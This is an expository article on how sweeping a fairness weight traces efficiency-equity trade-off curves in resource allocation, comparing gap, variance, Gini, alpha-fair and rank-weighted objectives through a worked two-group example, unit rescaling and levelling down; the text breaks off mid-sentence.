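# Trade-off Curves Between Efficiency and Equity in Resource Allocation: How Sweeping a Fairness Weight Traces Them

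## Dividing a limited resource: total outcome, inequality and the frontier between them

Resource allocation is the problem of dividing a limited supply, such as donor organs, landing slots, network capacity or places in a housing programme, among people or groups who could all use it. Two common aims are efficiency, which usually means the total benefit to recipients, and equity, or fairness, which concerns how that benefit is distributed among them. Much quantitative work measures equity by how unequal the shares are. The aims conflict because recipients rarely benefit equally from the same amount of a resource. Maximising only the total benefit puts those who benefit most per unit first and may leave the others with nothing.

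A trade-off curve describes this conflict for a given problem. Each point pairs a total benefit with a level of inequality, so the curve shows how much total benefit a planner must give up to reach a more even division. The usual way to compute the curve is to add a weighted fairness term to the objective and solve the problem repeatedly with different weights.

### The allocation problem

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, write down a version that covers many applications. Each recipient $i$ gets exactly one option $a$ from a menu, each option uses up an amount $c(a)_k$ of resource $k$, and the total use of each resource cannot exceed the supply $R_k$:

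$$\sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, c(a)_k \le R_k \quad \text{for every resource } k,$$

where $x_i(a)$ is 1 if recipient $i$ gets option $a$ and 0 otherwise. An allocation that respects all the limits is feasible.

Every feasible allocation gives each recipient a utility $u_i$, a number that measures how much that recipient benefits. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, let utility be profit, negative cost or any other measure of benefit that suits the case. It might be quality-adjusted years of life for a transplant or minutes of delay avoided for an airline. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, call the set of all utility vectors that feasible allocations produce the "utility set", an idea they trace to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1947. The planner then chooses one point from that set.

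Suppose ten divisible units of a resource are split between two equally large groups, A and B. Each unit gives A a utility of 2 or B a utility of 1. If A gets $x$ units, the utilities are $2x$ and $10-x$, so the possible outcomes form a straight line from (0, 10), where B gets everything, to (20, 0), where A gets everything. Constant yields are a simplification. In *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems*, Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026) give the example of street sweepers, where adding a second sweeper halves the time between cleanings but adding a third shortens the new interval by only a third.

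### Total outcome

The total outcome is the plain sum of utilities, $T = \sum_i u_i$. In the example it is $2x + (10 - x) = 10 + x$, which is largest when A gets all ten units.

Bertsimas and colleagues offer two reasons for measuring efficiency by the sum. Planners already use it when they minimise total delay or maximise life-years gained. And where money can change hands, it is the only admissible criterion, since a larger sum leaves more to compensate the losers. The second reason is weaker in the cases that matter most here, such as kidney allocation, because nobody compensates the patient who did not get the kidney, so the inequality remains.

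Adding utilities also assumes that a point of utility means the same thing whoever receives it. Analysts commonly normalise utilities, for instance by dividing each recipient's utility by the most that recipient could get. In the example, this makes A's utility $x/10$ and B's $1 - x/10$. The total is then 1 whatever $x$ is, so an even split no longer lowers it. The trade-off exists only if A's 2 points per unit are taken at face value, as they might be if the points were life-years or minutes.

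### Measures of inequality

Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, list eight widely used measures of spread, and there are many more. The gap, the variance and the Gini coefficient are three common ones. Minimum utility often appears beside them, although it is not a measure of spread. With $n$ recipients and mean utility $\bar u$, the formulas are:

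| Measure | General formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | $\max_i u_i - \min_i u_i$ | $\lvert 3x-10 \rvert$ |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2$ | $(3x-10)^2/4$ |
| Gini coefficient | $\sum_{i<j}\lvert u_i-u_j\rvert \,/\, (n\sum_i u_i)$ | $\lvert 3x-10\rvert \,/\, (20+2x)$ |
| Minimum utility | $\min_i u_i$ | the smaller of $2x$ and $10-x$ |

The gap depends only on the two extremes, so with more than two recipients it doesn't reflect the outcomes in between. The variance includes every recipient and gives disproportionate weight to large deviations. The Gini coefficient compares all pairs and divides by the total, so it has no units. It is 0 for perfect equality. When one party holds everything, Chen and Hooker's formula gives $1 - 1/n$, not the 1 they describe. This maximum is close to 1 in a large population but only 0.5 for two groups.

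Unlike the measures of spread, minimum utility is better when it is higher. It can also rank allocations differently from all of those measures at once. Bertsimas and colleagues compare the utility vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.45, 0.55, 0.72). The first has the higher minimum and the higher total, but the gap, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient are all lower for the second, mainly because its best-off member has less. Chen and Hooker raise a related objection to measuring fairness by equality at all, which is that an inequality measure can improve as much when differences among millionaires shrink as when the very poor become better off.

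### People and groups

The recipient $i$ may be a person or a group. Groups are the natural unit when individuals come and go but the categories persist. Kumar and Yeoh treat both cases, adding up or averaging each agent's or group's benefits over time. Groups are also a useful unit when there are fewer places than applicants, since some applicants must go without. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), which studies settings such as homelessness services, therefore evaluates an allocation by how groups fare under it, on the grounds that stricter guarantees from fair division theory are too demanding.

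Representing each group by its members' average benefit can cause two problems. The first is that maximising the sum of the averages differs from maximising the total benefit when group sizes differ. If ninety people average 2 and ten people average 8, the averages add up to 10, but the individual benefits add up to 260. Weighting each group by its size corrects this, and *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems* (Ogryczak, 2000) includes such weights in both the mean and the Gini coefficient. The second problem is that averages hide inequality within a group, which no weighting of the groups can correct. A group whose two members get 0 and 10 has the same average as one whose members get 5 each, so the measured gap between the groups is zero.

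### Dominance and the frontier

Each feasible allocation can be plotted as a point in a plane by its total and its inequality. One point dominates another if it has no less total and no more inequality, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of feasible points that no other feasible point dominates. The totals and inequalities for some divisions of the ten units are as follows.

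| Units to A | Utilities (A, B) | Total | Gap | Variance | Gini | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3.33 | (6.67, 6.67) | 13.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 15 | 5 | 6.25 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 6 | (12, 4) | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 8 | (16, 2) | 18 | 14 | 49 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 10 | (20, 0) | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

Equal utilities require unequal amounts of the resource: B needs twice as many units as A to end up level. Put the gap on the horizontal axis and the total on the vertical one. From the equal division, at gap 0 and total 13.33, a straight line climbs to gap 20 and total 20. Its equation is

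$$T = 13.33 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{gap},$$

so each unit of gap removed costs a third of a unit of total, at every point of the line. This is the exchange rate between the two aims, and it is constant here only because the yields are. A second line leaves the same starting point and falls to gap 10 and total 10. It holds the divisions in which B ends up ahead, and apart from the shared starting point all of them are dominated. Giving everything to B produces a gap of 10 with a total of 10, while giving A 6.67 units produces the same gap with a total of 16.67. The rising line is the frontier.

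### The frontier is not the Pareto set

Economists more often apply the word "Pareto" to the recipients themselves. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no feasible alternative makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This test uses every recipient's utility rather than two summary numbers, total outcome and inequality, and an allocation can pass either test and fail the other.

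All the divisions in the table are Pareto-optimal, including the one that leaves A with nothing, because helping A would mean taking units from B. So an allocation can be Pareto-optimal in individual utilities and still lie far from the frontier of total and gap. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024) also find that some Pareto-optimal ways to divide electricity among users are neither efficient nor fair by their measures. They advise the planner to search only between the division with the largest total and the one that is best for the worst-off user.

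The opposite failure, in which the frontier includes an allocation that is worse for everyone, is more troubling. In *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, Włodzimierz Ogryczak considers two allocations, with utilities (0, 0) and (2, 8). Both parties prefer the second, but the first has no inequality. The second therefore does not dominate it on mean and inequality, and (0, 0) remains on the frontier as its most equal point.

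The two-group example produces this if the ten units are indivisible and the planner may leave some unused. Giving three units to A and seven to B yields utilities of (6, 7), a total of 13 and a gap of 1. Discarding one of B's units yields (6, 6), a total of 12 and a gap of 0. No other use of the ten units reaches a gap of 0 with a higher total, so (6, 6) is on the frontier, even though B is worse off than at (6, 7) and A is no better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. The problem does not arise with divisible units, because the planner can always equalise utilities by moving a fraction of a unit.

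This happens because measures of spread depend on the differences between utilities, not on how high the utilities are. Minimising them without regard to the total can therefore favour an allocation that benefits no one. In Ogryczak's work on siting public facilities, a facility placed infinitely far away treats all its clients equally because it serves none of them. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, in which an allocation that gives every patient zero chance of a match has a perfect Gini coefficient of 0.

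Maximising the total never has this defect, because any gain to anyone raises the sum. Maximising the minimum can have a milder form of it. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, describes an isolated client who is far from every possible facility. All allocations that do the best for that client rank equally, so the planner may end up with one that leaves other people needlessly worse off. The standard remedy is to break ties by comparing outcomes for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on.

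### Where such problems arise

Organ allocation is the most common example. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the United States has allocated lungs since March 2023 by a composite score with six components, including survival on the waiting list and survival after the transplant. The recipients can also be regions. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) finds that merging regional waiting lists enlarges the set of achievable utilities, but that when regions differ, the policy with the largest total utility often leaves some region worse off than it was on its own.

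When storms reduce air traffic capacity, the regulator has to divide the delay among airlines. Bertsimas and colleagues modelled four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports, and measured each airline's utility as the delay it avoided compared with the existing first-come, first-served rule. The allocation with the largest total utility cut delay by roughly 10%, but some airlines got none of the reduction. Bandwidth allocation resembles the two-group example. A long connection takes up capacity on every link it crosses, so an administrator who maximises total traffic gives it nothing and serves the short connections. Bertsimas and colleagues use cases like this to build near-worst examples for the price of fairness, which is the share of the largest total that a fair allocation loses.

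In homelessness services, people respond differently to the same help. Intensive housing support, for example, may do far more for someone with a disability. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* reports that a policy can appear to favour one group when judged by how much people gained, and another when judged by how far they fell short. In ride matching, the allocation repeats all day, and inequality builds up over many small decisions. In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) model a broad class of such problems in which agents evaluate the resources, a central arbitrator assigns them, and the balance between utility and fairness can be adjusted while the system runs.

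A sweep starts from one of these problems and holds the recipients, the supply and the utilities fixed. The analyst picks a fairness weight, such as the λ in "total minus λ times inequality", finds the best allocation for it, records the total and the inequality, and repeats this for the next weight. In the air traffic study, the weight was α, the parameter of a family of welfare functions. At α = 0 the welfare function ignores inequality, and in the limit as α goes to infinity it depends only on the worst-off. Bertsimas and colleagues solved the same days' schedules at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and the infinite limit. These five solutions give at most five points on the trade-off curve. Any line drawn between them is interpolation, and if the resources are indivisible, there may be no allocation that corresponds to a point on that line.

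## How a fairness weight enters the objective, and what its units are

A sweep needs an objective with an adjustable parameter. This may be a penalty per unit of inequality, a share, an exponent or a list of weights attached to ranks, and 0.5 means something different in each. Even within one objective, its meaning can change if the same utilities are recorded in minutes instead of hours. The division of ten units, worth 2 points each to group A and 1 point each to group B, is simple enough to show this by hand.

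### Subtracting a penalty from the total

The most direct objective subtracts a multiple of an inequality measure $I$ from the total outcome $T$:

$$\max\; T - \lambda I.$$

At λ = 0, the objective is just the total. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the most equal allocation available, and the total only breaks ties between allocations with the same level of equality.

Take the absolute gap as the penalty. If A gets $x$ units and is ahead, the objective is

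$$10 + x - \lambda(3x-10) = 10 + 10\lambda + (1-3\lambda)\,x.$$

Each further unit for A adds 1 to the total and 3 to the gap. If λ is below 1/3, the gain in the total outweighs the penalty on the gap, so A gets everything and the total is 20. If λ is above 1/3, the solution is the equal division, with a total of 13.33. At exactly 1/3, these two allocations and every division between them tie. Apart from this tie, a sweep over λ finds only the two allocations, because the frontier between them is a straight line.

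The variance, $(3x-10)^2/4$, behaves differently because it rises faster as the gap widens. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$1 - \tfrac{3\lambda}{2}(3x-10) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{gap} = \frac{2}{3\lambda}.$$

The gap cannot exceed 20, so A still gets everything until λ reaches 1/30. Beyond that, the gap shrinks smoothly as λ grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite λ. At λ = 0.1, the gap is 6.67 and the total is about 15.56. At λ = 1, the gap is 0.67 and the total is 13.56.

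With the Gini coefficient, the allocation jumps again, but at λ = 13.33. Moving from "everything to A" to equality lowers the total by 6.67 and the Gini coefficient by only 0.5, so the weight has to be large before the move raises the objective. The resource and the groups are the same in all three cases, but the weight that first changes the allocation is 1/3, 1/30 or 13.33.

Some authors, including Ogryczak, subtract the penalty from the mean instead of the total. With $n$ recipients, a weight of $a$ against the mean equals a weight of $\lambda = na$ against the total. The difference matters when populations vary in size. Doubling the example to two groups like A, two like B and twenty units doubles the largest total but leaves the largest gap at 20. The jump then moves from $\lambda = 1/3$ to $\lambda = 2/3$ when the penalty is subtracted from the total, but stays at $a = 1/6$ when it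 is subtracted from the mean.

### The convex combination

Kumar and Yeoh use a weight that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\max\; (1-\beta)\,T + \beta F,$$

where $F$ is a fairness score for which higher is better. If $F$ is simply the inequality measure with its sign reversed, dividing by $1-\beta$ turns this into the penalty form. The two weights are related by

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

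Chen and Hooker write the same combination with λ instead of Kumar and Yeoh's β, and a λ of 0.5 in one paper can correspond to a λ of 1 in another. Kumar and Yeoh had to make this conversion when they compared their method with Simple Incentives, an earlier ride-sharing method whose objective is the total plus β times fairness. To put both methods on one axis, they set their own weight to β/(1+β).

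The conversion also changes how a sweep spaces its points. Steps of 0.1 in β, from 0 to 0.9, correspond to λ = 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9. Half of the range of β covers λ between 0 and 1, and the last tenth covers everything above λ = 9. With the variance penalty, the first step lowers the total from 20 to 15.33, and the other eight steps together lower it by two more.

No λ corresponds to β = 1, because the total drops out of the objective there. If $F$ is the negative gap and the planner may leave units unused, utilities of (0, 0) then score as well as (6.67, 6.67). At any β slightly below 1, the total breaks the tie in favour of (6.67, 6.67). A sweep that ends at exactly β = 1 can therefore produce a last point with a far lower total than the point before it, only because nothing breaks the tie.

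The utilities at β = 1 also depend on $F$, which need not be an inequality measure. If $F$ is the minimum utility, they are (6.67, 6.67). If $F$ is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, they are (10, 5), with a total of 15, which is as close to equality as the sweep gets.

### α-fairness

The α-fair objective has no separate fairness term. It transforms each utility and adds up the results:

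$$W_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1,\\[2mm] \displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

A small gain to someone at utility $u$ adds $u^{-\alpha}$ per unit to this sum. At α = 0 that value is 1 for everybody, so the objective is total utility. The larger α is, the faster the value of a gain declines as the recipient becomes better off, and as α goes to infinity only the worst-off person counts. Setting α = 1 gives proportional fairness, also known as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the utilities.

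Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced the α-fair family for communication networks in 2000. In *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012), Borst, Walton and Zwart point out that α = 2, with suitable weights on the users, describes how the internet's TCP protocol shares bandwidth. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same formula as the objective for learning agents.

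In the example, moving one unit from B to A gains A 2 points, each worth $u_A^{-\alpha}$, and costs B 1 point worth $u_B^{-\alpha}$. The best division balances the two:

$$2\,u_A^{-\alpha} = u_B^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u_A}{u_B} = 2^{1/\alpha}.$$

| α | Ratio of A's utility to B's | Utilities (A, B) | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | (20, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | (13.33, 3.33) | 16.67 | 10 |
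| 1 | 2 | (10, 5) | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | (8.28, 5.86) | 14.14 | 2.43 |
| ∞ | 1 | (6.67, 6.67) | 13.33 | 0 |

Raising α therefore produces the divisions that the gap penalty skips. Li and colleagues show the same movement for two electricity users with quadratic utilities. As α rises, the solution moves along part of the set of Pareto-optimal allocations, from the one with the largest total to the one that is best for the worse-off user.

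At α = 1, which is proportional fairness, each group gets five units regardless of the yields. Since $\log(2x) = \log 2 + \log x$, A's higher yield only adds a constant to the objective, which doesn't change the best split. The split would still be equal if each unit brought A 200 points instead of 2.

When α is 1 or more, every utility must be above zero. Suppose a housing programme has fewer places than applicants, and an analyst gives the unsuccessful applicants a utility of 0. The objective is then minus infinity for every possible allocation, so it cannot be used to rank them. To avoid this, the analyst has to assign a positive baseline utility to people who get nothing, and the choice of baseline affects the answer.

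Although the formula looks unlike "total minus inequality", it does contain both. Write each recipient's share of the total as $s_i = u_i/T$. Then

$$\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} = T^{\,1-\alpha} \sum_i s_i^{\,1-\alpha},$$

which is a power of the total times a quantity that depends only on the shares. *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009) derives a whole family of measures from five axioms, with α-fairness, entropy and Jain's index (a fairness score common in networking) as special cases. In the version that one of its authors summarises in an encyclopedia article, Lan (2019), in *Fairness*, the members of the family have this same product form.

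The factorisation shows that α is harder to interpret than λ because raising α changes both the measure of inequality and the weight on it, while raising λ only puts more weight on a fixed measure. Lan remarks that people readily accept the ordering of α = 0, 1 and infinity, but that it remains unclear what it means to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2.

### Rank-weighted sums

A generalised Gini function weights people by their position in the distribution. Sort the utilities from worst to best, $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and maximise

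$$\sum_i w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0.$$

Equal weights give the plain total, up to a constant factor. Putting all the weight on $u_{(1)}$ gives the minimum utility. Between these extremes there are $n$ weights to choose instead of one parameter, so a sweep needs a rule for changing them jointly.

*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) uses an equivalent form that makes such rules easier to find. Let $U_i$ be the sum of the $i$ lowest utilities. The objective equals $\sum_i (w_i - w_{i+1})\,U_i$, with $w_{n+1} = 0$. For a service with 1,000 users, an analyst can sweep a single weight ω that is easy for a planner to interpret, placing ω on the combined utility of the 100 worst-off users and 1−ω on the total utility of all users.

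Sorting makes the problem harder to solve, because nobody knows in advance who will end up in which position. Ogryczak gets around this with the identity

$$U_k = \max_t \Big( k\,t - \sum_i \max(t - u_i,\, 0) \Big),$$

which a linear program can represent with a few auxiliary variables for each $k$. By contrast, α-fairness needs a nonlinear solver for every α except the two extremes.

With two groups, the gap penalty turns out to be a rank-weighted sum as well:

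$$T - \lambda\,\text{gap} = (1+\lambda)\,u_{(1)} + (1-\lambda)\,u_{(2)}.$$

If the worse-off group has weight 1, the better-off group has weight $w = (1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. The jump at $\lambda = 1/3$ corresponds to $w = 1/2$.

The family gets its name from the weights $w_i = (n-i+1)/n$, which fall in equal steps. With these weights, the sum equals $\frac{T}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} - G\right)$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient. (Do and Usunier's formula for $G$ omits the constant $1/n$.) For two groups, the weights are 1 and 1/2, the values at which all divisions from equality to "everything to A" tie.

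Small changes to such formulas can change which allocation is chosen. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, discuss a food-bank model by Eisenhandler and Tzur that maximises $T(1-G)$. With two groups this is the total minus half the gap, so in the example it selects equality. They also discuss a model by Mostajabdaveh and colleagues for siting disaster shelters, which maximises $T + \mu(1-G)T$ with μ between 0 and 1. In the example, this amounts to a gap penalty with a weight of at most 1/4, below the 1/3 needed to change the allocation. Sweeping μ from 0 to 1 therefore gives the same allocation throughout, with B at zero.

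### What happens when the units change

Suppose we record all utilities on a scale 100 times larger, as when we convert euros to cents. The groups and the resource are unchanged, so the solution should be too. The total and the gap both become 100 times larger, so the weight on the gap can stay the same. The variance becomes 10,000 times larger, so its weight must be divided by 100. The Gini coefficient is a ratio and does not change, so its weight must be multiplied by 100 to match the larger total.

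| Inequality measure | λ at which the solution first changes | The same point in β | λ on the larger scale | β on the larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.0333 | 0.032 | 0.000333 | 0.00033 |
| Gini coefficient | 13.33 | 0.930 | 1,333 | 0.99925 |

If multiplying all utilities by $c$ multiplies the measure by $c^k$, the weight must be multiplied by $c^{1-k}$ to keep the same trade-off. Here $k$ is 1 for the gap, 2 for the variance and 0 for the Gini coefficient, so the weight on the gap has no unit, the weight on the variance has the unit "one over utility", and the weight on the Gini coefficient has the unit of utility. Readers therefore can't tell how much fairness counted from "λ = 0.1" for a variance penalty unless they also know the unit in which utility was measured.

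An analyst who forgets the adjustment solves a different problem. With the variance penalty and λ = 0.1, the total in the original units falls from 15.56 to 13.36, and the allocation becomes nearly equal. With the Gini penalty and λ = 20, the allocation is equal on the original scale, but A gets everything on the larger one.

The β form makes this dependence on units easy to miss, because β runs from 0 to 1 whatever the units are. On the larger scale, a grid of β values from 0.1 to 0.9 gives only the division with the largest total under the Gini penalty, and only almost equal divisions under the variance penalty. Either result could be mistaken for a property of the problem, such as "fairness has no effect here", when it is a consequence of the unit.

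Chen and Hooker's main objection to convex combinations is that the weight is hard to interpret, particularly when the fairness term is in units other than utility. Adding years of life to one minus a Gini coefficient means adding a quantity to a ratio, and experience with patients or budgets doesn't suggest how many years a tenth of a Gini point is worth. Analysts can cope by trying a range of weights, as Chen and Hooker do in their later work, *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2022), where they combine a classifier's training loss with a welfare function for loan applicants and try weights from 0.1 to 100.

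Putting both terms in the same unit removes part of the difficulty, because the weight on the gap is then the amount of total utility the planner would give up to make the gap one unit smaller. Chen and Hooker object that this doesn't determine the right amount. Their example combines total and minimum utility, where the units match but the choice of weight is just as open. The objection is fair, but it is separate from the problem of units. A planner can at least debate how much total utility to give up per unit of gap, whereas the amount given up per Gini point changes whenever the unit of utility does.

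Removing the units does not make two fairness measures comparable either. Lan considers three users who receive 1, 2 and 3 in one allocation and 1, 10 and 100 in another. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest is 0.33 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so by this measure the first is 33 times as fair. Jain's index is 0.86 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so by that measure the first is about twice as fair. Both measures are unitless and lie between 0 and 1, but the same weight on each would produce a different amount of equality.

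### Why α survives a common rescaling

Multiplying every utility by $c$ multiplies the α-fair objective by $c^{1-\alpha}$, or adds a constant if α = 1. Neither changes which allocation is best, so α needs no adjustment. Borst and colleagues prove a converse for networks. Among objectives that average a smooth, increasing and strictly concave function of each user's bandwidth, only the weighted α-fair functions rank allocations the same way after all bandwidths grow by a common factor.

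The proof shows that the rescaled objective must be a linear function of the original one. For each user's function $f$, the ratio $-u f''(u)/f'(u)$ therefore equals the same constant, α, at every $u$. Only powers and the logarithm satisfy this. Rank-weighted sums also rank allocations the same way after a common rescaling, but the theorem does not cover them because each user's weight depends on everyone else's utility.

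Rescaling only one group's utility can have the same effect as changing its weight. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses the fact that giving one agent a weight of $w$ in the α-fair sum is equivalent to multiplying that agent's utility by $w^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

The identity from *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* also works in reverse, so multiplying one group's utilities by $c$ gives that group a weight of $c^{1-\alpha}$. When α is above 1, a group therefore counts for less if its benefits are recorded in units that give larger numbers. Changing the units leaves the weight unchanged only when α = 1.

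Dividing each group's utility by the most that group could get is a rescaling of this kind. In the example, it removes the difference in yields, so every α above 0 gives each group five units. Total utility in the original units is then always 15, so the sweep over these α produces only one point. Without the rescaling, the total was 16.67 at α = 0.5, 15 at α = 1 and 14.14 at α = 2.

### Normalising both terms

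A milder repair leaves the individual utilities alone and rescales the two summary numbers. Let $T_{\max}$ and $I_{\max}$ be the total and the inequality at the allocation with the largest total, and let $T_{\text{eq}}$ and $I_{\min}$ be their values at the most equal one. The objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\frac{T - T_{\text{eq}}}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{eq}}} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}.$$

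Along the frontier, both fractions run from 0 to 1 whatever the units, so recording utilities in cents no longer matters. The weights for different measures also become closer in size. In the example, the solution first changes at β = 0.5 for the gap, 0.33 for the variance and 0.5 for the Gini coefficient, compared with raw values of 0.25, 0.032 and 0.93. An even grid in β now has a reasonable chance of finding the solutions that a sweep can reach.

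The cost is that β now depends on the end points of the particular problem. In terms of the original penalty,

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\text{eq}}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}.$$

The more equality reduces the total outcome, the larger the numerator, and the more heavily the same β penalises inequality. Suppose each unit brought B only 0.01 points instead of 1. Equalising the groups would then give each about 0.1 points, reducing the total from 20 to about 0.2, or by 99%. With the normalised gap penalty, equality would still be optimal for any β above 0.5, as in the original example. A raw weight of λ = 0.5 makes equality optimal in the original example, where it reduces the total by a third, but not in this one.

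Normalisation is therefore useful for drawing a curve but risky for setting a policy. If an air traffic regulator normalises each day's schedule separately and keeps β fixed, the amount of efficiency it will give up to reduce inequality by one unit changes with the day's weather. Using the end points from one reference day for every day avoids this, because the normalisation is then only a fixed change of units.

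### Levelling down

The weight affects whether a sweep picks a levelled-down allocation. When the objective penalizes the absolute utility gap between two groups, the better-off group's utility has a coefficient of $1-\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, this coefficient is negative, so a gain to that group lowers the objective even if the other group loses nothing.

In the original example, where units move freely between the groups, this does no harm. Suppose instead that B can use only five units and the planner may leave some idle. Below λ = 1/3, A still gets everything. Between 1/3 and 1, the best outcome is (10, 5), with each group using five units. Above 1, it is (5, 5), with A using two and a half units, B using five, and two and a half staying idle. At λ = 2, for instance, (10, 5) scores 15 − 10 = 5, while (5, 5) scores 10.

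The philosopher Derek Parfit made levelling down a standard objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, blinding the sighted so that nobody sees better than the blind would be an improvement in at least one respect. Many egalitarians accept this and reply that equality is one value among several, so a levelled-down outcome can be better in one respect and worse overall. A gap penalty with λ below 1 fits that reply, because it lowers the score of (10, 5) for its inequality but never by enough to justify throwing A's benefit away. With λ above 1, the penalty outweighs A's benefit, so the objective treats levelling down as better overall and the reply no longer applies.

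Ogryczak calculates how large a penalty's weight can be before this kind of conflict becomes possible. Converted to weights against the total, his limits for $n$ recipients are 1 for the absolute gap and $n/\sqrt{n-1}$ for the standard deviation. A penalty of $T \cdot G$, where $T$ is the total and $G$ is the Gini coefficient, avoids the conflict at a weight of 1, which gives the food-bank objective $T(1-G)$.

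The variance has no such limit, because any positive weight can make a gain to the better-off group count as a loss if utilities can differ enough. With two groups, this happens whenever the gap exceeds $2/\lambda$. Changing units without rescaling λ therefore does the most damage here. At λ = 0.1 the critical gap is 20, which the example never exceeds, and the solution with B's limit in place is still the harmless one with a total of 15.56. On the scale 100 times larger, the same λ gives a critical gap of 0.2 original points. The best outcome is then (5.2, 5), with a total of 10.2 and 2.4 units unused.

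### How minimising the Gini coefficient can leave the Pareto set

Another weakness of the Gini coefficient comes from dividing by the total. Utilities of (10, 5) and (1, 0.5) have the same coefficient, 0.17, so cutting everyone's benefit by nine-tenths does not change the measured fairness. Lan notes that, under scale-invariant measures in general, an allocation that leaves resources unused can be as fair as one that uses them all.

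Minimising the Gini coefficient alone can select an allocation that is worse for everybody, and so not Pareto-optimal. Adding total utility to the objective helps only while the weight is moderate. If B can use at most five units, (5, 5) scores higher than (10, 5) once the weight λ on the Gini penalty exceeds 30. This threshold is in units of utility, so it would be 3,000 if every utility were multiplied by 100.

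Dividing by the total is harmless in one setting. Do and Usunier study recommendation systems that spread a fixed total of user attention over items, so minimising the Gini coefficient of exposure is the same as maximising the corresponding rank-weighted sum. If the system divides each item's exposure by its merit, the total is no longer constant and the equivalence fails.

Any objective that increases with every individual utility, as the plain total does, avoids the problem, because a change that helps one person and hurts nobody raises the objective. Examples are α-fairness at every finite α and generalised Gini functions with all weights positive.

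It does not quite cover the extreme case where only the minimum utility counts. In that case (10, 5) and (5, 5) tie, as allocations do in Ogryczak's example of the isolated client, and a solver may return either.

A drawback of monotone objectives is that a large enough gain to the rich can always make up for some loss to the poor. Chen and Hooker show that for α of 1 or more, perfect equality can tie with inequality of any size. At α = 2, utilities of (10, 10) score the same as roughly (5.03, 1,000). They note that this does not happen when α is below 1. The worse-off party can still end up with nothing, however, since (10, 10) ties with (0, 40) at α = 0.5.

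## Which points a sweep finds and which it misses

A sweep over λ may miss part of the frontier. For each weight, the solver finds a point where a line of slope λ touches the set of feasible outcomes, and for some frontier points no such line exists. Weights that are close together can also produce points that are far apart.

### Pushing a line against the frontier

Put inequality $I$ on the horizontal axis and total outcome $T$ on the vertical one. All points with the same score $s = T - \lambda I$ lie on the line

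$$T = s + \lambda I,$$

which has slope λ and crosses the vertical axis at $s$. Maximising the score means pushing this line upwards, without tilting it, for as long as it still touches a feasible point. The solutions are the points it touches last. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* describes the same construction for engineering designs with two objectives to minimise, where the line moves down and to the left.

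A frontier point is supported if it is optimal for at least one weight. For that weight, no feasible point lies above the line of equal weighted score through the point. A string stretched over the feasible points would touch the supported points and pass above the unsupported ones.

Where the frontier is smooth and curved, the line touches it at the point where the frontier's slope is λ. In the two-group example with the variance $V$ as the penalty, the frontier is $T = 13.33 + \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{V}$, which has slope $1/(3\sqrt{V})$. The solution for λ = 0.1 is therefore at a variance of 11.1 and a total of 15.56, where the slope is 0.1. At a corner of the frontier, a range of weights gives the same point. On a straight stretch, all the points tie at a single weight, and any other weight gives a better score to one of the two ends than to the points between them. This is why the two-group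 solution jumps under the gap penalty.

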